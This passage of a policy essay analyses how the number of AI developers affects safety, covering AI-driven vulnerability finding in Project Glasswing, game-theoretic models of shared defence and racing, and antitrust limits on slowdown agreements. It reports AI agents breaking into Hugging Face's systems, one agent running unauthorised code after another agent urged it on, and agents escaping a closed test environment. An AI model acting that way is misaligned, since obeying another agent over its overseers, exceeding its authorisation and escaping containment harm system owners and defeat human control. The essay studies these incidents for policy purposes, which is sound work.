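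Some agents changed their minds easily, which is more worrying for the containment argument. One recognised that running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems would be wrong, and paused. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and carried on. If a rogue system can persuade a rival's AI, it might not have to defeat it, and one developer's failure could spread to systems that were sound to begin with. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, but other developers' systems would also need to resist such messages before anyone relied on them to contain a rogue one.

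## Defence: finding flaws, fixing them and buying time

Rogue AI systems and human hackers mostly break into computers the same way, through unfixed software flaws. Fixing those flaws protects against both, whoever holds the models. But defence involves several tasks that follow different rules, so how many parties should have a powerful model depends on which task is delaying the others.

### One flaw, three rules

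Billions of devices use wolfSSL, a free software library that helps them communicate securely. According to Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL that would have let an attacker forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity. The attacker could have set up a fake bank website that looked genuine.

Finding a flaw like this follows the best-shot rule. Only one party had to find it, and every user of wolfSSL could then benefit, as long as the finder told the programmers who maintain the library. Suppose one team has a 60% chance of finding a flaw and four weaker teams have a 5% chance each. If the teams search independently, adding the four weaker ones raises the overall chance only from 60% to 67%. Improving the best team's chance to 80% would help more than adding all four.

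Installing the fix follows the total-effort rule. If 95% of two billion devices install it, 100 million are still exposed, and each further percentage point protects another 20 million, whoever owns them.

A connected network is closer to the weakest-link rule. An employee's out-of-date laptop might accept a fake login page, and an attacker who gets a password that way may be able to reach the rest of the company. The table shows the difference, assuming each machine has the same independent chance of having the fix.

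| Chance that a machine has the fix | Share of separate machines still exposed | Chance that a network of 100 has at least one exposed machine |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 99.997% |
| 99% | 1% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

Raising the share of patched devices from 50% to 90% removes four fifths of the exposure for people with separate devices, but it does almost nothing for a network that attackers can break into through any one unpatched laptop. Companies can make their networks less fragile, for instance by requiring a second proof of identity besides a password, so that attackers need more than one unpatched laptop to get in.

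Vaccines go through similar stages. One laboratory can develop a vaccine for the whole world, but the protection then depends on how many people get it. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, an outbreak shrinks once more than two thirds of people are immune. Eradication follows the weakest-link rule. Smallpox, for example, could have returned from any country where it was still spreading.

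### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and declined to sell it to the public. The company thought the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws, and it didn't yet have safeguards that would reliably stop customers from using it for attacks. Its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside partners that would use the model for defence: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, Apple and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

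The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. By late May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model.

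At first, confidentiality agreements limited what the partners could say about their findings. Anthropic relaxed these limits in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. The change matters under the best-shot rule because a discovery protects only the finder if it is kept secret.

In June, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access to security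 professionals it had vetted (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The company expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced tools.

### How much did people fix?

Anthropic also used its models to scan open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. The May figures below come from the company's progress report and Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and include flaws of every severity.

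| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws confirmed as fixed | 97 | 217 or 629 |

Both November figures for fixes come from Anthropic. Its public ledger listed 217, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives 629 from a separate tally. The difference probably comes from how Anthropic records fixes. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counts 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of known flaws in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

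VulnCheck is too harsh in calling 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings "a staggering failure", because maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about, and outside reviewers had checked only 6,376 of the findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Maintainers had fixed 4% or 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, depending on the count. Even 12% is poor. At the average pace since May, fixing the rest would take about four years, and more reports keep arriving.

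Maintainers need about two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's own reviewers couldn't keep up either. In October the company began offering free scans whose results go to maintainers without human review, as described in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026). Maintainers get these reports sooner but have to check them themselves. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 such reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and not yet judged nine. By contrast, outside reviewers confirmed 94% of the findings they checked. Curl is only one project, and probably a hard one to find flaws in, but its maintainers had to spend time on every report they rejected.

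Companies did much better with their own code. In about three weeks, Anthropic's business customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. Anthropic thinks this went faster mainly because the companies didn't have to coordinate with volunteers. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Companies usually wait for a fix before disclosing a flaw, so they had probably fixed most of these.

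When Anthropic launched a programme for infrastructure and open-source software in October, it conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough (Anthropic, 2026).

### Few finders, many fixers

The best-shot rule suggests giving the strongest model to a few good finders. A thousand more searchers with the same model would often find the same flaws. VulnCheck reports that duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in eight weeks, and Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says different models increasingly find the same flaws.

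This overlap makes a head start more valuable, but only if defenders use it to fix flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and defenders and attackers each have a model that can find 90 of them. If both models find the same 90 and the defenders have fixed them all, the attackers find nothing. If the models' findings are independent, the attackers can expect to find nine of the ten that remain. But if the defenders have fixed only 12, the attackers can expect to find 78 unfixed flaws in the first case and about 79 in the second.

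Having the best model also doesn't guarantee finding every flaw. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos. In November, the security firm Alt Security described dozens of flaws in software built on a standard Anthropic created for connecting AI to other systems. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the firm got past security checks in a product from Amazon Web Services, one of the original Glasswing partners. Many of the flaws it had reported privately had still not been fixed.

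Fixing flaws requires much wider access than finding them. The hospital, water company or volunteer that runs a piece of software knows what else a change might break. They may also need to try an attack to see whether a flaw is real, and safeguards on public models tend to block that. Hugging Face ran into the same obstacle in July and turned to an open-weight model.

But every organisation with access is another way in for outsiders. If each had a hypothetical 1% chance per year of letting someone misuse its access, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be 39% for 50 organisations and 87% for 200. Outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's login on the day of the announcement. Ram Varadarajan, who runs a security company, told SiliconANGLE that the controlled release had "failed at its weakest link" (*Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted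 Claude Mythos AI model*, 2026).

Anthropic has tried to get around this by giving people the model's results without direct access to the model. Since August, its business customers have been able to use Claude Mythos 5 to scan their code and suggest fixes, but they can't ask it to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access. That seems right, though a suggested fix also reveals where the flaw is, and the Firefox experiment showed that attackers can work backwards from a fix. A dishonest customer could submit somebody else's open-source code as its own. Knowing who the customers are should deter some of this, but that would be hard with hundreds of thousands of them.

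### Preparation or restriction?

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2025 that non-proliferation (keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading) should not be the main answer to misuse. A new capability is expensive at first, so only a few leading developers have it, but the cost then falls until many others can afford it. Preventing this spread indefinitely would require increasingly intrusive control over computing and research, which could itself endanger democracy.

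Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies should use it to make society harder to harm. For pandemics, she recommends antivirals that work against many viruses, a universal flu vaccine, and factories that can quickly expand production. Rescorla similarly advises putting more effort into limiting the damage from misuse.

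One reader of Toner's essay worried that attack might be too much easier than defence. If people could make nuclear weapons from dirt in their gardens, no amount of preparation would be enough, and extreme surveillance might start to look necessary. The reader's more ordinary example was how easily someone could break into a water treatment plant. Another reader found this partly reassuring, since such attacks are already easy but very few people attempt them. That is a fair point about water plants, but less reassuring for attacks that today's would-be attackers can't carry out without help.

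People who want to restrict some capabilities for longer can also point out that nobody knows how much time defenders will need. If preparations are late, a developer with a closed model can wait, but not once it has published the weights, as AISI (the UK's AI Security Institute) notes. The software developer Simon Willison, who doesn't work for Anthropic, made a milder case for restriction at Glasswing's launch in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

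The two policies are less opposed than they sound. If a capability takes L months to spread and defenders need D months to prepare, people are exposed for

max(0, D − L) months

Restriction increases L, and preparation reduces D. The table uses invented figures to compare them, starting from a capability that spreads in six months.

| What needs protecting | Months defenders need | Months exposed | With a year's more restriction | If preparation takes half as long |
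|---|---|---|---|---|
| A web browser | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A power grid's control systems | 24 | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| People facing a new engineered virus | 60 | 54 | 42 | 24 |

In the power grid example, the two policies work equally well. For the virus, halving the preparation time does more than another year of restriction. But D falls only if people work to reduce it.

### Months for software, years for viruses

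Glasswing's head start lasted four to five months. In June, Anthropic expected many companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, but Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about three months later. Z.ai had first held them back for two weeks while approved security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks may be enough to fix one serious flaw, but would make little difference if there were thousands.

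For browsers and other software that updates itself, a few months is often enough, so Toner's approach works well. It works less well for power stations and water systems, where operators may run the same machines for decades and can't easily switch them off to install an update. Anthropic says infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix", as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*. The company has offered models and technical help to more than half of US states.

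From January 2027, Anthropic will also normally give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before it publishes the details, because another model may find the same flaw in the meantime. It will negotiate longer deadlines for infrastructure. A deadline encourages maintainers to hurry, but if they miss it, publication helps attackers too. Whether 30 days is better than 90 therefore depends on whether maintainers are slow because they don't care enough or because they have too much to do. The pleas to slow down suggest that they have too much to do.

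In biology, defenders have much less time relative to what they need. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first widely tested vaccines that December. This was extraordinarily fast, but more than a million people had already died, and producing and distributing enough doses took far longer. Vaccine designers also usually need to know which virus they are targeting, whereas programmers can fix a flaw before anyone attacks it. And governments can't vaccinate a whole population overnight, since some people will refuse.

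Better ventilation, stocks of good masks and early detection of outbreaks protect against many viruses. Putting them in place takes years and a lot of money, so governments should start well before a model can design a dangerous virus. Until these defences are ready, the case for restricting that capability is much stronger than in cybersecurity. Amodei made roughly this argument in his reply to the open-weights letter.

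Restriction may also hinder defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. A nurse doesn't need a model that can design viruses to give a vaccine, so access to such a model could be limited to a few vetted laboratories, for discovery, without slowing down everyone else. In cybersecurity, the many people who check and fix flaws often need much the same abilities as attackers. But restricting models' biological abilities for five years would require every capable developer to hold back, including those in other countries, and open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones. The smaller burden on defenders is therefore a reason to restrict virus design now, but not to postpone ventilation and masks.

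### Does AI now favour attackers or defenders?

Rescorla thought in July that AI favoured attackers in cybersecurity and might continue to do so for some time. The scores Z.ai published for GLM-5.3 partly support this view. On CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The gap with the older Mythos Preview is smaller. In one comparison, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

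Defenders can use GLM-5.3 too, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. But even with equally good models, attackers need only one working attack, while defenders need thousands of people to install fixes. AI has sped up finding flaws much more than installing fixes, which helps attackers for as long as there is a backlog of uninstalled fixes. Cost doesn't hold attackers back much either, since GLM-5.2, the previous version, already cost roughly half as much to run as comparable closed models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

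There is less evidence of actual damage. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and concludes that the danger has been exaggerated. But defenders found and reported these flaws, so we would also expect a low figure if defence were working. Blanco relays Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to it.

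That absence of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because someone running an open-weight model privately leaves no record with its developer. This also makes the autumn's outages and cyberattacks hard to interpret. According to EconoTimes, Jeremie Harris, who runs Gladstone AI, warned in November that rushed fixes can themselves cause disruption and that the evidence may not show who carried out a particular attack.

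The balance between attackers and defenders probably differs between old and new software. A company can scan a new program with the best available model and fix what it finds before attackers see the code. Anthropic hopes this will eventually give defenders a permanent advantage. Attackers have the advantage against old systems whose owners rarely update them, and more powerful models won't change that until the owners repair or replace those systems.

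## How the number of parties changes each one's effort

Someone who runs an old water system may put off repairs because they are expensive and most of the harm from a break-in would fall on other people. AI developers also decide how much to spend on safety, and the amount may depend on how many other developers there are. Most of the calculations so far kept each party's care the same as other parties joined or left.

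Varian treats care as a choice. Party i gains vᵢ if the system works, and each unit of its effort costs cᵢ, so its payoff is

P(F(x₁, …, xₙ))vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

As before, F combines everyone's efforts by whichever rule applies, and P(F) is the chance that the system works. Varian looks for equilibria, meaning sets of choices in which no party wants to change its own choice as long as the others keep theirs.

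### Who does the work

A party acting alone adds effort until the gain from another unit equals that unit's cost, so that vᵢP′(x) = cᵢ. Suppose P(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ, which means each unit of effort removes the same share of the remaining risk. The party then stops when the risk of failure falls to cᵢ/vᵢ. For example, a developer that values success at ten times the cost of a unit of effort will accept a 10% risk.

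Suppose three developers would accept risks of 5%, 10% and 25% on their own. Under the total-effort rule, the first does all the work. Once it has reduced the risk to 5%, the others have no reason to add anything, because the risk is already lower than they would accept. Varian gets the same result for the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, the third developer's effort determines the risk. The other two would like a lower risk, but any extra effort from them would be wasted, so they match the third and everyone faces a 25% risk.

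The weakest-link rule also allows worse outcomes. If every developer expects the others to do nothing, each one's best choice is to do nothing too. Any common level of effort, from zero up to what the least careful developer wants, is an equilibrium. Varian expects the parties to settle on the highest of these levels, since they all prefer it.

Total effort has only one equilibrium, and in it the parties do too little. Suppose a developer acting alone would accept a 10% risk. The risk stays at 10% however many identical developers there are. With five, a 2% risk would be best for the group, because each unit of effort benefits all five. If the developers differ, the one with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work, even if another could do it more cheaply.

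### Is it the number or the differences?

Under the weakest-link rule, adding a sixth developer identical to the first five doesn't change how much effort each one makes, because the newcomer wants the same level of effort as the others. Varian finds that this level is also best for the group, since a newcomer raises total costs and total benefits in the same proportion.

The result changes if developers have different costs. A larger group is more likely to include one for which safety is very expensive, and that developer sets the level. The table uses invented figures in which each developer gains 1 if the system works. The identical developers all have a unit cost of 0.15, while the others have random costs spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.25.

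| Developers | Weakest link, identical costs | Weakest link, different costs | Total effort, different costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 18% | 12% |
| 5 | 15% | 22% | 8% |
| 10 | 15% | 23% | 7% |

The percentages are average risks of failure. In this model, differences between developers raise the risk under the weakest-link rule, but their number alone does not. Merging two equally careful developers would not lower the risk, while making the least careful one care more would help everyone. A tenth developer would add no risk if it had as much to lose as each of the other nine. In practice it might have less, since a start-up has less revenue and reputation to lose than a company with a hundred million customers.

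But Varian's group includes only the parties that choose the effort. Suppose five identical developers each gain 1 from safety at a unit cost of 0.1, and so accept a 10% risk. If the public also has 95 at stake, the best level for developers and public together would be a 0.5% risk. The developers would all agree on a risk twenty times higher than that.

The result also requires overall safety to equal the minimum exactly. If any developer's failure is enough for a catastrophe and the failures are independent, the number of developers matters again, partly because having more of them discourages effort. A developer gains less by preventing its own failure if another will probably fail anyway. If five identical developers would each accept a 5% risk alone, then in their most careful equilibrium each lets its risk rise to 6.6%. The combined risk is then 29%, instead of the 22.6% it would be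 if each stayed at 5%. If each would accept 10% alone, the only equilibrium is for nobody to make any effort. Real companies would hardly stop all effort, but it seems plausible that they would make less of it as their number grows.

### Experiments with students

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the three rules in two-player laboratory games. As the theory predicts, people left the work to others least often under the weakest-link rule and most often under the best-shot rule. The results matched the theory closely when people chose one after another, and less closely when they chose at the same time. Gillet and Van Vugt note that the prediction also did well with three players, but that the results were different in larger groups.

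The best-known experiments with larger groups are by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes how groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University repeatedly chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. In each round a student earned

$0.60 + $0.20 × the group's lowest effort − $0.10 × the student's own effort

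Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 got only $0.10.

Within ten rounds, 72% of the students had dropped to the lowest effort. When the experimenters made effort free, 96% reached the highest effort by the fifth round. When effort cost money again, 84% fell to the lowest within five rounds. But when the same students played in fixed pairs for the same payoffs, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the pairs changed every round, effort showed no clear trend.

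The students all had the same costs and benefits, so on Varian's account group size shouldn't have mattered. It probably mattered because they doubted one another. If the others will choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance that all of them choose 7. A student therefore needs to be 50% confident in a single partner, but 84% confident in each of four others who choose independently, and 95% confident in each of fifteen. So adding parties can do harm even if they are all alike. Di Girolamo (2015) also found that groups of three coordinated better than groups of six, and these sizes are closer to the number of leading AI developers.

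It may help if everyone knows how much effort is enough. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) put students in Vienna into groups of ten and gave each student 20 tokens. If the group missed a threshold, every member lost €15. Under the weakest-link rule, each member had to contribute at least either 15 tokens or an unknown number from 10 to 20. Under the total-effort rule, the group's combined contributions had to reach either 150 tokens or an unknown number from 100 to 200. The students played once without communicating and once after making non-binding pledges.

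| | Known threshold, no pledges | Known threshold, pledges | Unknown threshold, no pledges | Unknown threshold, pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 30% | 90% | 2% | 15% |
| Total effort | 30% | 60% | 37% | 50% |

The percentages are the groups' average chances of reaching the threshold. Uncertainty hardly changed the average contribution, but it made a few people give up. With pledges and an unknown threshold, 5 of the 100 students in the weakest-link groups contributed nothing. At that rate, about 40% of randomly chosen groups of ten would include someone who contributes nothing, which leaves the group with no chance of reaching the threshold. This happened to 4 of the 10 groups. Under total effort, other members could make up for those who contribute nothing.

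There were only about ten groups in each condition, and earlier experiments had found that uncertainty also cut success under total effort, from 80% to 7%. The weakest-link groups reached the unknown threshold 15% of the time, but would have reached it 55% of the time if every student had contributed exactly 15 tokens. This still suggests that when regulators don't know how much safety is enough, setting a definite requirement that may turn out to be too low can be better than asking everyone to do "enough".

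Developers may also not know which rule they are playing under. In *Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang report a pilot in which seven Berkeley students chose security settings without knowing how the game worked. In 150 rounds, none of the three groups settled on an equilibrium predicted by the theory. The sample is too small to prove much, but the result is a reason to be careful with predictions that assume everyone understands the game.

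These results may not apply well to AI developers. The Texas students could earn at most about $35 in two hours, and they couldn't talk to each other. Developers can negotiate for years, they publish their safety policies, and staff who move between them know a lot about how each company works. They should therefore find it easier to coordinate than 15 silent students did. But a developer that skimps on safety may win its competitors' customers, whereas a student who chose a low effort saved a few cents and took nothing from the others. The experiments show that doubt about what others will do can be enough to reduce a group to the lowest effort, but not how often this would happen among companies, or what happens when low effort also brings a competitive advantage.

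### Races with a finish line

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds a prize for winning. In its model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can improve its chances by being more capable or less careful. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster, and the race favours teams that cut corners.

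A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level s depends on its lead Δ over the second team. The second team could overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which would give it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. It has no incentive to overtake as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. When Δ is smaller than e, the leader therefore chooses less safety the closer its rival is.

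The table shows the results of the model's formulas with e = 0.5. At μ = 1, carelessness can make up for a complete lack of skill, but skill matters much more at μ = 5.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 5 | 5 teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

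More teams usually mean a higher risk of disaster. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with two. The leading AI developers sell their models and publish test scores, so their situation is probably closer to the bottom row, where five teams are more dangerous than two in both cases.

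Promising to share the winnings can also lower the risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model to teams that promise to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner gives away half, and the teams regard those donations as 20% as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28. With five teams that know everyone's capabilities and μ = 1, the risk drops from 67% to 49%, which is most of the benefit of going down to two teams. However, a company that had just won the race might be powerful enough to break its promise.

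All these figures assume that the race ends when somebody wins. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that companies that enter a market later can have advantages. For example, they can copy the leader, as the companies that distil American models do. If losing the lead for a few months does a company little harm, it has less reason to cut corners to keep it.

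### When two firms slow down unprompted

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government order.

Each firm can set its speed of development anywhere from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, there is a constant danger of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

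If the danger is the same however far ahead of safety the leader is, the outcome depends on how λ, the rate at which disasters would arrive, compares with two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

Below the first cutoff, two firms that start from the same position can't sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing. Between the cutoffs, the firms can settle into either racing or restraint, depending on what they expect of each other. Above the second cutoff, a firm no longer gains by always racing, even against a rival that always races.

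Suppose that α = 0.6, β = 0.4 and g = 0.5 (invented figures, with time in years). The cutoffs then correspond to disaster risks of 9.5% and 26% a year. At 8% a year, both firms would race, even though the chance of disaster within a decade would be 57%. Firms that care only about profit therefore start to hold back much too late for the public. Fudenberg and Koh say they would start sooner if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. Faster safety research would also help, since the cutoffs fall to 4.9% and 14% at g = 0.75.

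Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. If firms discount future profits at 30% a year and the risk is 11% a year, they can sustain a safe pace only if each sees the other's progress within about five months. At 18% a year, they could tolerate a delay of nearly three years. Rivals may never see some models, such as the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI never meant to release.

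Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In their model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, because each team chooses only once. A team that learns its rival is close can respond only by cutting corners, whereas firms in a continuing race can hold back and threaten to race if the other does. Openness therefore seems better if developers expect to keep competing for years, but more dangerous if they think one of them is about to win permanently.

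Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, so it can't show how many firms would be too many. More firms would probably make restraint harder, because each would have to watch all the others, and a single firm with little to lose could put the rest at risk.

### Competing to look safe

Competition can also make companies more careful. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, explain that customers pay less for products they think are unsafe, and that a company with a bad safety record loses its reputation and may face lawsuits or new regulation. In Varian's model, this raises v, which is how much safety is worth to a developer. If v doubles, the developer accepts half the risk.

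Askell and colleagues doubt that these incentives are strong enough for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and many of the people it could harm aren't customers. A business buying an AI agent has good reason to avoid one that deletes its files, but little reason to care whether the same model would help a stranger attack a hospital. So competition should do more to make agents reliable than to prevent misuse.

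Public rankings such as FAR.AI's can help customers judge safeguards. When an attacker can choose among models, though, rankings protect the public only if they embarrass the lowest-ranked developer into improving its safeguards, but some of that developer's customers may have chosen its model because it refuses less often.

### Who should pay for a failure

Varian's remedies depend on the rule. Under total effort, the government should fine the party that can reduce the risk most cheaply, and the fine should equal the losses that a failure imposes on everyone else. With two parties, the first then maximises

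v₁P(x₁ + x₂) − v₂(1 − P(x₁ + x₂)) − c₁x₁

and stops when (v₁ + v₂)P′ = c₁, which is the best level for both. If a developer would accept a 10% risk on its own and a failure would cost others nine times as much as it costs the developer, the fine brings the risk down to 1%. For flaws in open-source software, the cheapest fixer may be a company with a powerful model and paid engineers, not the volunteer who wrote the code. That is an argument for charging the company for the repairs, even though it didn't create the flaw.

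Making one party always compensate the others in full doesn't work under the weakest-link rule, because everybody has to make an effort. The others would have no reason to protect themselves, and one of them would become the weakest link. Varian recommends a negligence standard instead, in which a court sets a level of due care and only parties that fell below it have to pay after a failure.

Suppose two developers each gain 1 from safety, at unit costs of 0.05 and 0.25. Left alone, they end up with a 25% risk, but the best level for the pair is 15%. If the court sets the standard there, both developers will want to meet it exactly, because one that did less would have to pay for the other's losses and any extra effort would be wasted. Each developer also knows from the standard what to expect of the other, which the students in Texas had no way of knowing.

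Courts act only after a failure, however, and a catastrophe could cost far more than a developer owns. A company that would already be bankrupted by a smaller fine has little reason to fear a larger one. For the worst risks, somebody has to check beforehand that developers are taking enough care.

### A common floor

FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard for safeguards is a floor of this kind. It draws on defences that some developers already use, so it is clearly defined, affordable and fairly easy to test. It would need to cover every closed model that could help with a given harm but could exempt weaker ones, which would spare small companies the cost.

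If only the least safe model matters, developers who exceed a minimum safety standard gain nothing for the public by doing so, and some may reduce their effort to the minimum. Regulators would have to raise the standard as attacks improve. Requiring safeguards also does little about open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. For those models, the standard would have to limit the capabilities a model can have when its developer publishes it.

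A developer can help by committing publicly before the others do. Varian finds that, under the weakest-link rule, parties that choose in turn and see one another's choices reach the highest level of effort that the least careful of them will accept. Under total effort, the party that goes first may instead commit to doing little and leave the work to the rest. Announcing strong safeguards early is therefore useful, but for shared work such as repairing open-source software, companies would do better to agree on their shares in advance.

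### Can competitors agree to slow down?

Such agreements may be illegal. Amodei published his proposal on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all voiced agreement that day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers accuse the companies of breaking antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, and say that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

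Amodei had foreseen the problem and wrote that the government didn't need to take part in talks between the companies but should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but didn't think it had to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can slow down without any agreement because each sees that racing would endanger its own profits. Similar behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a deal. But the firms in the model hold back because it makes them richer in the long run, so the subscribers could reasonably suspect the companies' motives even if the danger is real. The subscribers do lose something, though counting only their loss ignores people who have never paid for a chatbot and would suffer in a disaster.

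A company that slows down alone avoids the antitrust problem, but its competitors remain free to continue. A week after publishing *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, after its agents had again escaped a closed test environment.

The subscribers' lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. According to Fortune, the subscribers say they don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or a government agency for regulation. A minimum standard set by the government would largely address their complaint, and it would also bind an American developer that had never agreed to slow down.
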